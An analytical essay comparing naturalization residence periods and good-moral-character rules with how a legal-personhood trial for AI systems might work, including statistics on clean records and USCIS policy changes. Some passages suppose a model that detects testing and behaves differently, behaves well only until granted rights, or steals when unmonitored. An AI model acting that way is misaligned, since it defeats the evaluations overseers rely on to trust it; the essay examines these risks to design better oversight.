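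Officials who say that integration should come before citizenship tend to see the residence period as time for learning. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Giuseppe Pietrantuono found evidence that citizenship can also promote integration. They studied Swiss towns where residents had voted on individual naturalization applications, and compared immigrants who had narrowly won with those who had narrowly lost. Because such close votes are decided largely by chance, the two groups should have been alike in everything except the result. *Naturalization fosters the long-term political integration of immigrants* (2015) reported that the winners later voted more, knew more about politics and felt more able to influence it. *Catalyst or Crown* (2017) also found better social integration, with larger gains for marginalized groups and for people who had naturalized earlier in their stay.

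So a long wait may hold back some of the integration it is supposed to ensure. But the Swiss results do not show that a wait is useless. Swiss law at the time normally required twelve years' residence before an application, so even the early winners had been in the country for a long time. The studies cannot show what would have happened to people who became citizens after one year.

An AI system usually learns nothing during a waiting period. Developers train a model, fix its parameters and then release it, and an ordinary instance keeps nothing from a conversation once it has ended. Five years later the model would have the same information as on its first day, and that information would be five years out of date. A developer could build a system that goes on learning from its work, but each month would make it less like the system that officials had been observing. Its learning can therefore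 make the earlier evidence obsolete, whereas the nurse can learn while officials gather evidence.

A long wait can also show commitment, because someone who cared little about the country would be unlikely to put up with it. The nurse turns down jobs abroad, limits her visits to her parents and spends five years of a finite life. An AI system makes none of these sacrifices. It doesn't age, and while one instance waits in Ohio another can work in Singapore. The developer pays for the electricity, so the wait would mostly show that the developer was patient or well funded.

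An applicant who commits a crime during the five years can be denied citizenship and perhaps lose her green card, so she has a strong reason to behave. This helps keep the public safe during the wait, but it makes the wait a weaker test, because her record shows how she behaves when misconduct could lose her the chance of citizenship. She still has reason to behave after the oath, since she could lose her job, her license or her liberty.

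A residence period is awkward to apply to an AI system whether or not the system cares about legal standing. If it does not care, the prospect of losing that standing will not deter it. If it does care and can plan, it has a reason to behave well until the grant and no obvious reason afterward. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would help with the second case, because a system that already owned property would still have something to lose. This is a better argument for giving a system a limited right early and watching how it uses it than for requiring five years of good behavior while it is still property.

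### What a clean record proves about a person

Evidence of conduct is the purpose that transfers best, and the case for a naturalization template rests mainly on it. Some research has examined how long a person must stay out of trouble before the record is good evidence of later conduct. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), the criminologists Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura used more than two decades of records on about 88,000 people first arrested in New York State in 1980 to find when their risk of a new arrest fell to that of the general population of the same age. The time depended on the offense. People first arrested at eighteen for burglary reached that level after 3.8 years without another arrest, those arrested for aggravated assault after 4.3 years, and those arrested for robbery after 7.7.

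These figures make a period of about five years look reasonable for people who have done something wrong. Most applicants for naturalization have not, and their risk is low from the start. People in their late twenties commit fewer crimes than teenagers, so part of what looks like proof of reform is growing up, which AI systems do not do. Blumstein and Nakamura had tens of thousands of finished histories to learn from, and nobody has a comparable set for AI systems.

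Even for someone like the nurse, the human record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an officer knew nothing about human beings, her five years without an offense would be statistically compatible with a rate as high as 0.6 offenses a year, or one every twenty months. (The next few paragraphs give the same calculation, with n trials in place of five years.) Nobody believes her rate is that high, because officers also know how people generally behave. They have no such background for an AI system, so they would have to rely almost entirely on its own record.

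### Ten million actions in a day

The record could be enormous, though. A developer can run many instances at once, and this seems to make the waiting period almost unnecessary.

Suppose that a model does something seriously wrong in a fraction p of its actions, and that the actions are independent, meaning that the result of one says nothing about the result of another. The chance of n actions in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably possible, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

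(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. An observer who sees a hundred actions and no failure can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 percent.

If a developer runs 1,000 instances that take 10,000 actions each, and none of the ten million actions goes wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 in 10 million. By this measure, a model could complete its residence period in a little over eight hours, with the instances running in parallel at three seconds an action. A person who made ten comparable decisions a day would need more than 2,700 years to build up a record of the same length.

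A thousand instances of one model are not independent in the way a thousand nurses are, because they are copies of the same file and share any flaw in it, whereas nurses have different upbringings and weaknesses. Running more instances adds little evidence unless they meet different circumstances. Suppose the ten million actions cover only 200 kinds of situation, and the model always does the same thing in the same kind of situation. The developer has then made 200 observations and repeated each 50,000 times. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5 percent, which is 50,000 times higher than the figure the developer might advertise.

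Even that bound applies only to the kinds of situation that the trial drew from. A model might behave perfectly except when it controls a bank account that nobody is checking. If the trial never put it in that position, its record would stay clean however long the trial went on. If such accounts then came up in one of every thousand actions after deployment, and the model stole every time, its real failure rate would be more than 3,000 times the trial's upper bound, even though the bound was calculated correctly for the actions in the trial.

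A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which would put real use outside the trial altogether.

Scale causes a further problem even when the figure is right. Three serious failures in 10 million actions would be negligible for one nurse, but if a million AI instances each took 10,000 actions a day, the same rate would allow 3,000 serious failures daily. The state would have to decide whether it was licensing one applicant or a workforce of a million, and set the acceptable rate accordingly.

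### Whose clock runs

Someone has to decide whom a record belongs to before anyone can count it. Alexander and colleagues would reserve personhood for systems that are "suitably individuated," meaning that officials could tell one from another. Legal identity also starts from a registered date of birth, which for an AI system could be the day its training ended, the day its developer released it, or the day a particular agent started work.

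A residence period is harder to apply to AI systems because they can be copied. Suppose an agent has worked honestly for three years, and its owner then duplicates it along with everything in its memory. If both copies keep the three years, the owner could produce a thousand qualified applicants in an afternoon. If neither keeps them, anyone with access to the files could reset an applicant's residence period by copying it. Giving the years to the "original" does not help much, since the two are identical and the label would only reflect which computer the owner had used.

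Whether a new copy should get credit for the original's waiting period depends on what the wait is for. Evidence of conduct is mostly evidence about the model, so a new copy can fairly share in it. Social ties belong to the particular agent that people know. Something to lose belongs to whoever holds the property, and if an owner splits one agent with $10,000 into two, the state has to decide who owns the money and who answers for the old debts. A single waiting period can't measure all three. A legislature that cared mainly about evidence could attach the record to the model and make each agent apply separately for anything it wants to own.

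Retraining is the other difficulty. If any change to the model restarted the residence period, a developer whose system had behaved well for four years would hesitate to fix a newly discovered fault, and the rule would make the system less safe. If no change restarted it, the developer could win approval for a careful model and then turn it into a different one under the same name. Developers also commonly replace their models within a year or two, so most candidates would be replaced before they completed the period.

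The American rules on absence suggest a compromise. A short trip normally does no harm, a longer one creates a presumption that the applicant can rebut, and a very long one breaks her residence. Similarly, small corrections could leave an AI system's record intact. A larger retraining would create a presumption that the record no longer applied, which the developer could rebut by showing that the new version behaved like the old one on a large set of tests it had not seen before. A new model would start the period again. Changes to a model are harder to measure than days abroad, because a small adjustment to its parameters can have wide effects on its behavior. Officials would therefore need to test what the model does and could not rely on how much of it the developer had altered.

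Selection could also make the record misleading. A developer might start twenty versions of a model, watch all of them, and put forward only one that had stayed clean. Even if each version were bad enough to have only a 5 percent chance of passing the trial independently, the chance that at least one of the twenty would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Immigration officers don't face this problem, because nobody creates many applicants in order to submit the one with the best record. If developers registered every candidate before its trial began, as medical researchers register clinical trials, officials could see how many had failed.

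### What could replace years

If officials can learn little about an AI system from the number of years, they could instead count the range of situations in which it had worked and the number of times it was tempted to cheat. The arithmetic of the ten million actions also applies to temptations. If only 300 of those actions gave the model a chance to gain by cheating with little risk of discovery, then a clean record shows only that it cheats less than about 1 percent of the time when it has such a chance. This rate is more useful than the headline rate for judging a system that will hold property. If officials published both, developers would have a reason to include difficult cases in the trial.

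A third measure is stability across versions. If a model behaved in much the same way after each of five rounds of retraining, officials would learn something about how its developer works as well as about the model. Drug regulators inspect factories as well as pills for a similar reason. This record might outlast any one model, but it would belong to the company, and it would be odd to give an AI system rights because its developer has good habits.

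Each of these measures depends on someone choosing the situations. The nurse's five years included things nobody had planned, perhaps an illness, a bad landlord, a quarrel at work or a tempting error in her pay. Such surprises tend to come with the passage of time. Ten million actions in a single day all happen amid the same news, under the same laws, and with only the frauds that criminals have invented so far. Running more instances cannot show how a model would behave if a financial crisis began next year.

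Time also allows misconduct to come to light. "No failures" in a trial means only that nobody noticed any, and people often discover embezzlement years after it began. For both reasons, a legislature should probably keep some minimum period of real use, perhaps a year or two, in addition to whatever number of trials it requires. The exact length would be a guess at first, but officials could improve it by recording how long it took to discover each serious failure in systems already in use.

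### Participation before recognition

One proposal would impose a far longer wait than any naturalization law, and would apply it to AI systems as a class. In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and Sartor consider it unlikely that courts will recognize AI systems as persons without legislation. They rely on a study of American cases by the legal scholar Nadia Banteka, in which the most common condition for an artificial entity's personhood was a statute providing for it (45 percent), followed by the right to sue and be sued (15 percent). The second condition is circular, because an entity gets the right to sue by being a legal person.

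Novelli and colleagues suggest that AI systems might break the circle as corporations did, by first exercising rights and filling social roles in practice for a long time. Recognition would then confirm what people already took for granted. This resembles Carens's idea that membership grows out of participation and that the law should recognize it, but Novelli and colleagues are predicting what courts would accept, while Carens is arguing about what a state owes to people.

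An AI system without rights cannot build a record of exercising them. An applicant for naturalization is already a legal person during the residence period, so officials can examine how she has used her rights. If a model has spent five years as a company's property, its record shows how it behaves as property, which may be a poor guide to how it would use its own bank account.

There are ways to give AI systems a history of that kind. Novelli and colleagues mention the idea of writing a company's operating agreement so that an autonomous system takes legally recognized actions on the company's behalf. They also describe a view of legal personhood as a cluster of separate roles, such as owning property, making contracts and answering for harm, and expect judges to lean toward it. On that view, a legislature could grant the roles one at a time. It might let a system hold a small, capped sum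 for two years, with a human trustee who could freeze the account, and then review how the money was used. That would be close to the probationary stage that Britain enacted in 2009 but never put into effect.

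## Good moral character as a legal standard

An official reviewing how an AI system had used a small, capped sum would need a standard for judging that use. Naturalization law has a standard for people, good moral character, but Congress has never defined it. As ILRC (2025) explains in its response to a recent policy change, the statute only lists acts that rule it out.

### The statutory bars

Some acts rule out good moral character permanently. A murder conviction does so whenever it happened, and so does a conviction for an "aggravated felony" on or after November 29, 1990. Congress also excludes anyone who took part in Nazi persecution, genocide, torture or extrajudicial killing, and foreign officials who committed severe violations of religious freedom. A theft with a one-year sentence counts as an aggravated felony, even if the judge suspended the whole sentence and state law calls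 the offense a misdemeanor.

Other bars apply only when the conduct falls within the statutory period. Project Citizenship's *Week 3 Good Moral Character* (2015), training material from a nonprofit that helps people naturalize, lists among them 180 days or more in a penal institution, polygamy, an income mainly from illegal gambling, and being "a habitual drunkard." Most drug offenses, prostitution, and smuggling people into the country also count, as does false testimony to obtain an immigration benefit, the ground on which Kalman Berenyi lost his case.

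An applicant can avoid a few of the time-limited bars by proving extenuating circumstances. USCIS's officer manual lists these bars as willful failure to support dependents, an extramarital affair that tended to destroy an existing marriage, and unlawful acts that reflect badly on the applicant's character. Congress removed adultery from the statute's list of bars in 1981, but the immigration service kept this version in its regulation.

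A legislature could not copy this list unchanged for AI systems. Many of the bars depend on a conviction or time in jail, and a court cannot convict something that is not a legal person. The bar on false testimony would transfer more easily, because it depends on what the applicant told an official and does not require a criminal case.

### The average citizen

Even if an applicant falls outside all the classes Congress listed, an officer may find "for other reasons" that the applicant lacks good moral character. The regulation, *Good moral character* in the eCFR, requires officers to decide case by case, using "the standards of the average citizen in the community of residence." They may also consider conduct from before the statutory period if the applicant does not seem to have reformed since, or if the conduct bears on the applicant's present character.

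The word "average" should make the good moral character test undemanding, and courts have often treated it that way. In *Puciaty v. U.S. Department of Justice, Immigration & Naturalization Service* (2000), the only question was whether a man's failure to pay a $3,106 civil judgment showed bad enough character to refuse him citizenship, and the federal district court in Hawaii ruled for him. A 2020 law review article by Arastu describes judges who overturned refusals and wondered whether the naturalization laws really "require perfection in our new citizens."

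For many years, officers rarely went beyond the list. According to Fragomen, an immigration law firm, an applicant typically met the requirement if she had no history of crimes or other conduct that immigration law treats as a problem. She could sometimes repair a bad record, such as by paying the child support she owed.

### Conduct, danger and moral turpitude

In ordinary speech, character is a lasting disposition. An honest person would return a lost wallet next time as well as this time. Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so officers infer it from conduct, but under the statutory bars certain conduct decides the question without any inference. Someone who panicked and lied once under oath to an immigration officer legally lacks good moral character for the rest of the statutory period, even if everyone who knows him would trust him with their savings.

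The character standard does not assess dangerousness, which is a prediction that someone will cause harm. An eighty-year-old who committed murder at twenty can never qualify, even if she is now bedridden. A chemist who knows how to poison a reservoir but has never thought of doing so passes easily. Immigration judges consider danger when they decide whether to release a detainee on bond, but that is a separate decision with its own rules. This matters for AI systems because a system's abilities alone can make it dangerous. An officer who wrongly judged the nurse to be honest would have admitted one dishonest nurse, while the same mistake about a very capable AI system could lead to far more harm.

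Moral turpitude is a label for certain crimes that Congress has not defined. Courts usually describe it as base or depraved conduct that violates accepted moral rules, and they generally apply it to fraud and theft. They normally look at the legal definition of the offense and ignore what the defendant did or why, so stealing baby formula may be treated the same as stealing for fun.

A person can lack good moral character without committing a crime of moral turpitude. Simple drunk driving usually isn't such a crime, but in *Matter of Castillo-Perez* (2019), the Attorney General decided that two or more drunk-driving convictions within the relevant period create a presumption against good moral character. A person who has committed a crime of moral turpitude can also still have good moral character. Congress made an exception for a single petty offense, so an applicant with one minor theft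 may avoid the moral turpitude bar.

### From a checklist to a holistic assessment

On August 15, 2025, the agency told its officers to stop treating a record without bars as sufficient. USCIS's *Restoring a Rigorous, Holistic, and Comprehensive Good Moral Character Evaluation Standard* (2025) requires them to weigh everything known about an applicant and to look for evidence of good character as well as bad. The memo names six kinds of favorable evidence:

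- sustained involvement in an American community
- caregiving and family ties in the United States
- education
- stable, lawful employment
- length of lawful residence
- payment of taxes and financial responsibility

The unfavorable factors begin with the statutory bars, although the memo lists the permanent bars more loosely than the statute does. For example, it includes "crimes of violence" without mentioning that the sentence normally has to be at least a year. Officers must also consider any other act "contrary to the average behavior of citizens" where the applicant lives, including acts that are "technically lawful." The memo's examples are reckless or habitual traffic infractions, harassment and aggressive solicitation. Traffic infractions are a strange choice, since they break the law by definition.

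Unless a permanent bar applies, an applicant who has done wrong can help her case with evidence of reform. She can pay overdue taxes or child support, repay benefits she should not have received, comply with probation, mentor people with a similar past, or find credible people in the community to speak for her.

USCIS presents the change as a return to older practice. It says that before the early 1990s, officers treated the bars as a minimum and also considered volunteer work, family responsibilities and rehabilitation. Congress then widened the definition of aggravated felony in 1990 and added more fixed bars in 1996, and officers came to equate good character with the absence of a bar. *USCIS Increases Officer Discretion in Assessing Good Moral Character for Naturalization Applicants*, published by the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favors less immigration, calls the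 memo the first policy to expressly tell officers to consider positive factors. Both accounts could be right if the older officers weighed such evidence without a written instruction. The think tank also reports that on August 29, two weeks after the memo, USCIS tightened its guidance on applicants who had voted or registered to vote unlawfully, or had falsely claimed to be citizens.

USCIS has a reasonable legal argument. Congress wrote the "for other reasons" clause, and the regulation calls for an individual judgment against a community standard, so officers who checked only for bars were doing less than the law allows. The agency also argues that citizenship is the greatest benefit in immigration law and that applicants should have to show more than an absence of wrongdoing to receive it.

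It is less clear how much the memo raised the standard. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project calls it more stringent than the previous approach, "which required a showing that it was more likely than not" that the applicant had good character, but the memo restates that same burden of proof. The memo changed what an applicant has to prove. Before, she mostly had to show that she had not done certain things, but now she has to show that she is "worthy of assuming the rights and responsibilities" of a citizen.

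The list of favorable factors also doesn't describe the average citizen well. Most American adults do not have a bachelor's degree, and the Census Bureau found in 2023 that fewer than a third had volunteered through an organization in the past year. Suppose the nurse has a brother with a green card who left school at sixteen, lives alone, works irregular shifts and keeps to himself. He has never broken a law, and millions of citizens live as he does. Under the old practice, he would have passed along with his sister. Under a holistic assessment, he has little in his favor beyond his years of residence and his tax returns, and an officer following the memo could reasonably approve or deny him. If the standard is the average citizen, he should still pass.

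Education and steady work are also doubtful evidence of character. They depend heavily on health, family money and the local job market, and many fraudsters are well educated. Caregiving is better evidence because it usually requires the person to give something up.

### Family support and public benefits

The agency went further on November 4, 2026, in memo PM-602-0201. Immigration lawyer Lerner (2026) stresses in *USCIS Just Made Your Family's Benefits Record a Naturalization Question* that the memo changes what officers look for but does not change any statute or regulation. Officers must now review how an applicant has supported her dependents, whether she kept any promise to support an immigrant she sponsored, and how she obtained and used public benefits.

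The duty to support one's children is the oldest of these. Project Citizenship's *Can a Person Who Owes Child Support Apply for Naturalization?* explains that even before the memo, this duty applied without a court order and extended to children abroad. The memo makes it easier to find a breach, because an officer may now treat a child's receipt of means-tested benefits (aid limited to people with low incomes) as possible evidence that the parent failed to provide support. The failure still has to be willful. Indo American News' *New USCIS guidance on good moral character determination for N-400 application* gives the example of a parent who has enough money but deliberately refuses support.

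USCIS will now count a breach of a sponsorship contract against a sponsor who applies for citizenship herself. Someone who brings a relative to live permanently in the United States usually signs this contract, Form I-864, promising to support the relative at or above 125 percent of the federal poverty line. According to Lerner, the duty lasts until the relative becomes a citizen or has credit for forty quarters of work, about ten years. Under the statute in the govinfo edition, federal agencies could already pursue a sponsor for money owed, and a sponsor who failed to report a change of address already faced a civil penalty.

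USCIS applies the same reasoning to people who signed Form I-134 or I-134A, which sponsors used for migrants admitted temporarily on humanitarian grounds. *USCIS revisará si los residentes que buscan la ciudadanía estadounidense incumplieron promesas* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, notes that the memo acknowledges these forms create no equivalent legal duty. A deliberate failure to keep the promise can still count against the person who made it. Officers are clearly judging character separately from law here, which is defensible because most people would think less of someone who promised to support a refugee and then simply stopped.

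The provisions on public benefits are harder to defend where they go beyond fraud. An applicant who committed fraud by lying about her income, using several identities or failing to report a change that ended her eligibility may fail the character test without any conviction. But the memo also covers lawful benefits if an officer concludes that the applicant received them through "intentional avoidance of self-sufficiency." *Lograr la ciudadanía estadounidense, más complicada*, from the Mexican news outlet Uno TV, gives the example of someone who stops working or sharply cuts her hours to keep food or housing aid, with no legitimate personal or medical reason. *US Issues New Guidance Affecting Green Card Holders Applying for Naturalisation* (Kessie, 2026) reports that officers judge this by what an average member of the community would recognize as avoiding self-sufficiency.

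Under the USCIS memo, officers cannot refuse an applicant merely because she is poor or disabled or has lawfully received benefits, and they must consider why she needed the help and what she did to support herself. The agency recognizes that some programs have income limits above 125 percent of the poverty line, so a sponsor may have kept her promise of support even though her relative received aid. The memo took effect immediately and covers pending applications. Officers will question applicants about these matters in detail after USCIS issues further guidance and a revised Form N-400. USCIS has given no date for the form.

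Even with those limits, the memo is a marked change. In *Public charge and advising permanent residents* (2020), ILRC told lawyers that naturalization has no "public charge" test and that lawful use of benefits does not disqualify anyone. The public charge rule asks whether an immigrant is likely to depend on the government, and it applies mainly to those seeking admission or a green card. USCIS broadened that rule in 2026 too, so that officers consider means-tested benefits such as food stamps and housing assistance received from September 18. Naturalization still has no formal public charge test, but an officer who asks whether an applicant worked as hard as her neighbors would expect will often review the same benefit records.

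Tax has produced the sharpest dispute so far. Bloomberg Law's *Citizenship Hurdles Pile Up as DHS Puts Taxes Under Microscope* found refusals based solely on an IRS payment plan or a request for more time to file. Lawyers said officers had previously counted a payment plan in an applicant's favor. Sarah Krieger of the National Immigration Law Center argued that a refusal on that one fact violates the statute, the regulation and the agency's "own recent policy," because a holistic assessment has to consider everything else. USCIS replied that tax compliance is a long-standing legal requirement. That is true, but it does not answer her objection that one fact decided these cases, as it would have under a checklist. An applicant who keeps to an agreed payment plan is also doing what the IRS asked.

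### The British good character requirement

British law is even less specific. The British Nationality Act 1981 requires an adult applicant to be "of good character" but lists no bars and has no equivalent of the average citizen standard. The Home Secretary must be satisfied that the applicant meets the requirement, and the details are in Home Office guidance to caseworkers, which ministers can rewrite without a vote in Parliament.

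The guidance relies mostly on presumptions. Caseworkers normally refuse anyone who has ever been sentenced to at least twelve months in prison, is a persistent offender, or has committed a sexual offense or one that caused serious harm. They also normally refuse applicants who were deceptive in dealings with the Home Office in the last ten years, which is twice the usual American period. Caseworkers also look at tax, debts, associations with extremists and whether the applicant is notorious in her community. Debt alone does not normally count against someone who is making reasonable efforts to pay it, so an applicant in Britain on a payment plan should fare better than the Americans whose refusals Bloomberg Law reviewed.

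Like the American officers, caseworkers are supposed to consider the whole person. In *Hiri* (2014), the High Court quashed the refusal of citizenship to a serving British soldier with a speeding conviction because officials had applied their policy mechanically, without properly weighing the other evidence about him. The judge said that neither a conviction nor the lack of one settles whether someone is of good character.

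In February 2025 the Home Office added a rule that caseworkers will normally refuse citizenship to anyone who entered the country illegally, however long ago, and anyone who arrived without the required permission after a dangerous journey, such as a small-boat crossing. The government defends the rule as a matter of respect for immigration law. Critics object that it excludes recognized refugees because of how they fled, although the Refugee Convention asks states to make naturalization easier for refugees as far as possible.

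The rule is a weak measure of character. It treats a man who crossed the Channel at nineteen to escape a war the same as one who crossed to evade a criminal charge, and forty blameless years in Britain would not normally help either of them. It makes more sense as a deterrent to people who have not yet crossed. A government may want that, but an official who applies the rule learns almost nothing about the applicant's honesty or kindness.

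### Three weeks too early

The best-known American case on good moral character shows how odd the standard can be. In October 1939 Louis Repouille, a father of five, used chloroform to kill his thirteen-year-old son, who had suffered a brain injury at birth. The boy was blind and mute, had deformed limbs, and had spent his life in a small crib. A jury convicted Repouille of second-degree manslaughter and recommended the "utmost clemency," and the judge suspended his prison sentence and put him on probation.

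Repouille applied for citizenship in September 1944, a little less than five years after the killing. In *Repouille v. United States* (1947), a federal appeals court reversed a lower court's decision to grant him citizenship. Learned Hand, writing for the majority, accepted that Repouille had behaved well throughout the period apart from this one act. He wrote that if Repouille had waited about three more weeks to apply, he would have become a citizen "without question." The court dismissed the application but left him free to file another.

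Repouille's character did not change between September and October, but filing three weeks later would have changed the result. In this respect, the law was measuring a record from which old entries drop out, rather than a trait. The cutoff would be less clear-cut today. Officers can now consider conduct from before the statutory period, and depending on the exact offense, a similar conviction and suspended sentence after 1990 might count as an aggravated felony and bar an applicant for life.

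Hand still had to decide whether the killing counted against Repouille, and he used community approval as the test. He held that a judge must apply the moral standards of the time, not his own, but admitted that he had no reliable way to find out what they were. The jury had convicted Repouille of second-degree manslaughter, a crime that does not cover deliberate killing, even though this killing was plainly deliberate. Hand took the verdict as a sign that the jurors wanted to excuse the father. As evidence of the opposite attitude, he cited a Massachusetts father who was serving a life sentence for a similar act. He concluded that "only a minority of virtuous persons" would think such a killing justified as long as private individuals carried it out.

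Judge Jerome Frank dissented because he thought judges were badly placed to guess at public opinion. He would have sent the case back so that both sides could offer evidence of what people believed. In its 2025 memo, USCIS cites *Repouille* when it concedes that a test of "moral conventions" may be difficult, but adds that difficulty does not make the test empty. Frank's objection still applies, because an officer today has no more evidence than Hand had of what an average resident of the applicant's town thinks about working fewer hours to keep a housing benefit.

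Bars that expire make less sense for an AI system than for people, who can come to regret what they did. A model that committed fraud five years ago and has not been retrained since will probably do it again in the same situation, so officials would want to know what the developer had changed.

### The same conduct in two states

Horst Nemetz was a German citizen living in Virginia, in a long private relationship with another man. Virginia treated their sexual conduct as a crime, while many other states did not. A federal judge refused him citizenship because he had broken Virginia law. The appeals court reversed that decision in *Nemetz v. INS* (1981).

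The court reasoned that the Constitution gives Congress the power to set a uniform rule of naturalization. If state criminal law decided such cases, Nemetz would have good moral character in one state and lack it in another. The court instead asked whether his conduct harmed the public or merely offended someone's personal morality. It found no public harm in consensual conduct between adults at home.

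Nemetz had the same disposition wherever he lived, so a test of character as a trait could not have depended on his address. Relying on Virginia's law would have measured what Virginia's legislature approved of. The court instead tested conduct, asking whether the applicant had harmed the public. This test is narrower than what most people mean by character, since a person can be mean and dishonest in private without harming the public. But an official can apply it without guessing at the neighbors' opinions.

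The average-citizen standard has never been fully reconciled with this reasoning. The immigration service's current regulation, written ten years after *Nemetz*, still tells officers to apply the standards of the applicant's "community of residence," and the 2025 memo repeats the idea several times. In principle, two permanent residents with identical lives, for instance in openly polyamorous households that break no law, could receive different decisions in rural Utah and San Francisco. In practice, officers probably avoid most such differences because few of them know what the average citizen of a given town believes.

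A local standard would be much harder to apply to an AI system, which may talk to people in Utah, San Francisco and Lagos at once. If a legislature used the average opinion of the system's users, approval would partly measure how likable the developer had made the product. The approach in *Nemetz* doesn't depend on location, because officials can look for harm to other people wherever the system runs. They would still have to decide which harms count, and a company with a popular product would have a strong incentive to lobby for a short list.

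## How officials judge character in practice

Officers judge an applicant's character from a file and an interview, whether the legal test is harm to the public, as in *Nemetz*, or the standards of the average citizen. Bad conduct leaves more records than good conduct, so the file usually has the most detail on what the applicant has done wrong.

### The file and the interview

The FBI checks the nurse's fingerprints against its records of U.S. arrests and convictions. USCIS also runs her name through security databases. NPR's *2025 was one of most volatile years ever for U.S. naturalizations* reports that the agency says it screens social media for "anti-American activities." An officer learns little from these checks about her life before she immigrated, and nothing about conduct that never reached the police or the internet.

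The applicant's own answers supply some of the information missing from government records. In 2022, *Citizenship Disparities* (Ryo and Humphrey) described a 20-page application with 115 questions. The applicant must say whether she has ever committed a crime for which she was not arrested. Most people have, if petty offenses count. An applicant who admits to one gives the officer evidence that was in no database. A lie will usually go undetected, but if the officer discovers it, it can bar her from showing good character even if the offense itself would not have.

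This also endangers applicants who are merely careless. They must answer so many questions about jobs, travel, donations and associations that mistakes and omissions are common, and Arastu describes officers who treated such inconsistencies as false testimony. She thinks the government could probably raise some doubt in every case. Legally, a false statement counts only if the applicant made it to obtain the benefit, so forgetting a weekend in Toronto should do no harm, but the officer decides whether the applicant forgot.

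Since the 2025 memo on holistic assessment, applicants also have to supply evidence in their own favor. Simbeck, Kludt and Shore, three immigration lawyers, suggest receipts for charitable donations, certificates, letters from places where the applicant volunteers, and affidavits from neighbors or friends. This evidence favors people whose good deeds produce paperwork. Someone who sends money to a sick cousin and watches the neighbors' children after school may be kinder than a regular donor, but she has no receipts. Letters are also weak evidence because the applicant chooses who writes them, so a letter mostly shows that she knows someone willing to write one.

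### Asking the neighbors

From 1802 to 1981, an applicant for U.S. citizenship had to present two witnesses who could testify to her qualifications, according to USCIS's *Resumption of Personal Investigations of Aliens Applying for Naturalization* (2025). Congress dropped the requirement partly because it thought an investigation, including neighborhood inquiries if necessary, could assess character better. The immigration service then let those inquiries lapse too, so for more than three decades officers usually had neither witnesses nor neighbors to consult.

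The investigations that USCIS has revived cover the area around an applicant's home and workplace, normally for the five years before she applied. Officials may contact neighbors, landlords, employers, coworkers and business associates, El Cronista reports. The agency's fraud and national security directorate decides with field office heads which cases to investigate, and it can waive the investigation for an individual or a whole class of cases.

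USCIS may investigate an applicant who does not provide letters of support when asked. Because it prefers letters from citizens, those most likely to be investigated may be people who know few citizens well, such as the nurse's solitary brother. Keeping to oneself is poor evidence of dishonesty, and an investigator would learn little from his neighbors.

Neighbors are more useful on questions of fact than on character. They can say whether an applicant lives at the address on her form, or whether the husband who qualified her for the three-year route lives there too. Their opinions of her character depend heavily on who they are, and she cannot choose them as she chooses her letter writers. If an officer asks about her at work, her employer also learns that the government is looking into her, which could harm her even if the officer finds nothing.

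### Answering an unfavorable finding

If an investigation turns up unfavorable information that could lead to a denial, USCIS must tell the applicant and let her respond, according to El Cronista. This helps correct mistakes of fact. If the FBI's record showed an arrest but not that the prosecutor had dropped the charge, the nurse could bring the court papers. The chance to respond helps less against a neighbor's impression that she is rude or secretive, because no document can refute it.

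It may not help at all when the officer objects that she has proved too little, because then there is no accusation to answer. Before August 2026, if the file did not establish that an applicant qualified, officers were supposed to request more evidence or warn her that they intended to refuse. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS announces new evidentiary policy to reduce frivolous immigration benefits* (2026) reports that they may now deny a request without doing either. EY's *United States updates USCIS policy guidance that authorizes discretionary denials* (2026) describes the change as covering "certain benefit requests." If officers apply it to naturalization, the brother could learn that they wanted more evidence of good character only when he reads the denial.

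He could still ask for a hearing and then go to court. The hearing costs $780 if he files online and $830 on paper. A rule proposed in June 2026 would raise the fees to $1,425 and $1,475, according to *Naturalization Trends* (2026), an analysis of agency data by the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group. The rule would also end reduced fees and waivers for low-income applicants.

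### Refusals over tax

The refusals over IRS payment plans and filing extensions show that a single tax record can decide an application. An extension gives a taxpayer more time to file but not to pay, so someone who gets one and pays after the deadline owes a civil penalty. The denials typically called this "an unlawful act that adversely affects your moral character." USCIS is right that the payment was late, but it is doubtful that this shows much about character, since millions of citizens file for extensions every year and some of them surely underpay.

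Bloomberg Law gives several examples. In Memphis, USCIS denied a woman with no immigration violations shortly after her husband had taken the oath. If the couple filed a joint return, as most married couples do, the agency drew opposite conclusions from the same tax record. USCIS denied another applicant over her spouse's payment plans. In Phoenix, it denied a man over a payment plan after approving him for a ceremony. He had held a green card for nearly forty years and has decided to wait a few years before trying again. All twelve lawyers at one firm had seen a similar decision.

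These examples came from lawyers with clients to defend, and nobody has published a count, so they do not show how common such refusals are. Lora Ries of the conservative Heritage Foundation defends the wider change, arguing that good moral character had become a "low hurdle" because officers looked only for negative marks, even though the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Her argument supports asking the Phoenix man for evidence, but he had forty years of residence to offer. Doug Rand, a former senior USCIS official, expects lawyers to win appeals against these denials.

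### What the approval figures show

In April 2025 USCIS approved 88,488 applications, the most in any month since it began tracking monthly figures in 2022. In January 2026 it approved 32,862, the fewest up to then. Approvals fell further in the spring, according to figures compiled by the National Foundation for American Policy.

| Month | Applications received | Approvals | Denials | Denial rate | Pending over six months |
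|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 93,866 | 88,488 | 8,604 | 8.9% | 118,459 |
| September 2025 | 87,903 | 71,181 | 7,198 | 9.2% | 118,313 |
| October 2025 | 169,159 | 58,692 | 6,852 | 10.5% | 130,810 |
| January 2026 | 46,385 | 32,862 | 4,970 | 13.1% | 198,235 |
| May 2026 | 49,534 | 17,038 | 3,757 | 18.1% | 441,362 |

Approvals fell by about 55,600 from April 2025 to January 2026, almost entirely because officers finished far fewer cases rather than because they judged character more strictly. Officers denied fewer people in January than in April, although their denial rate was higher. If the rate had stayed the same, they would have approved about 34,500 people in January instead of 32,862, so the higher rate accounts for about 1,600 of the fall.

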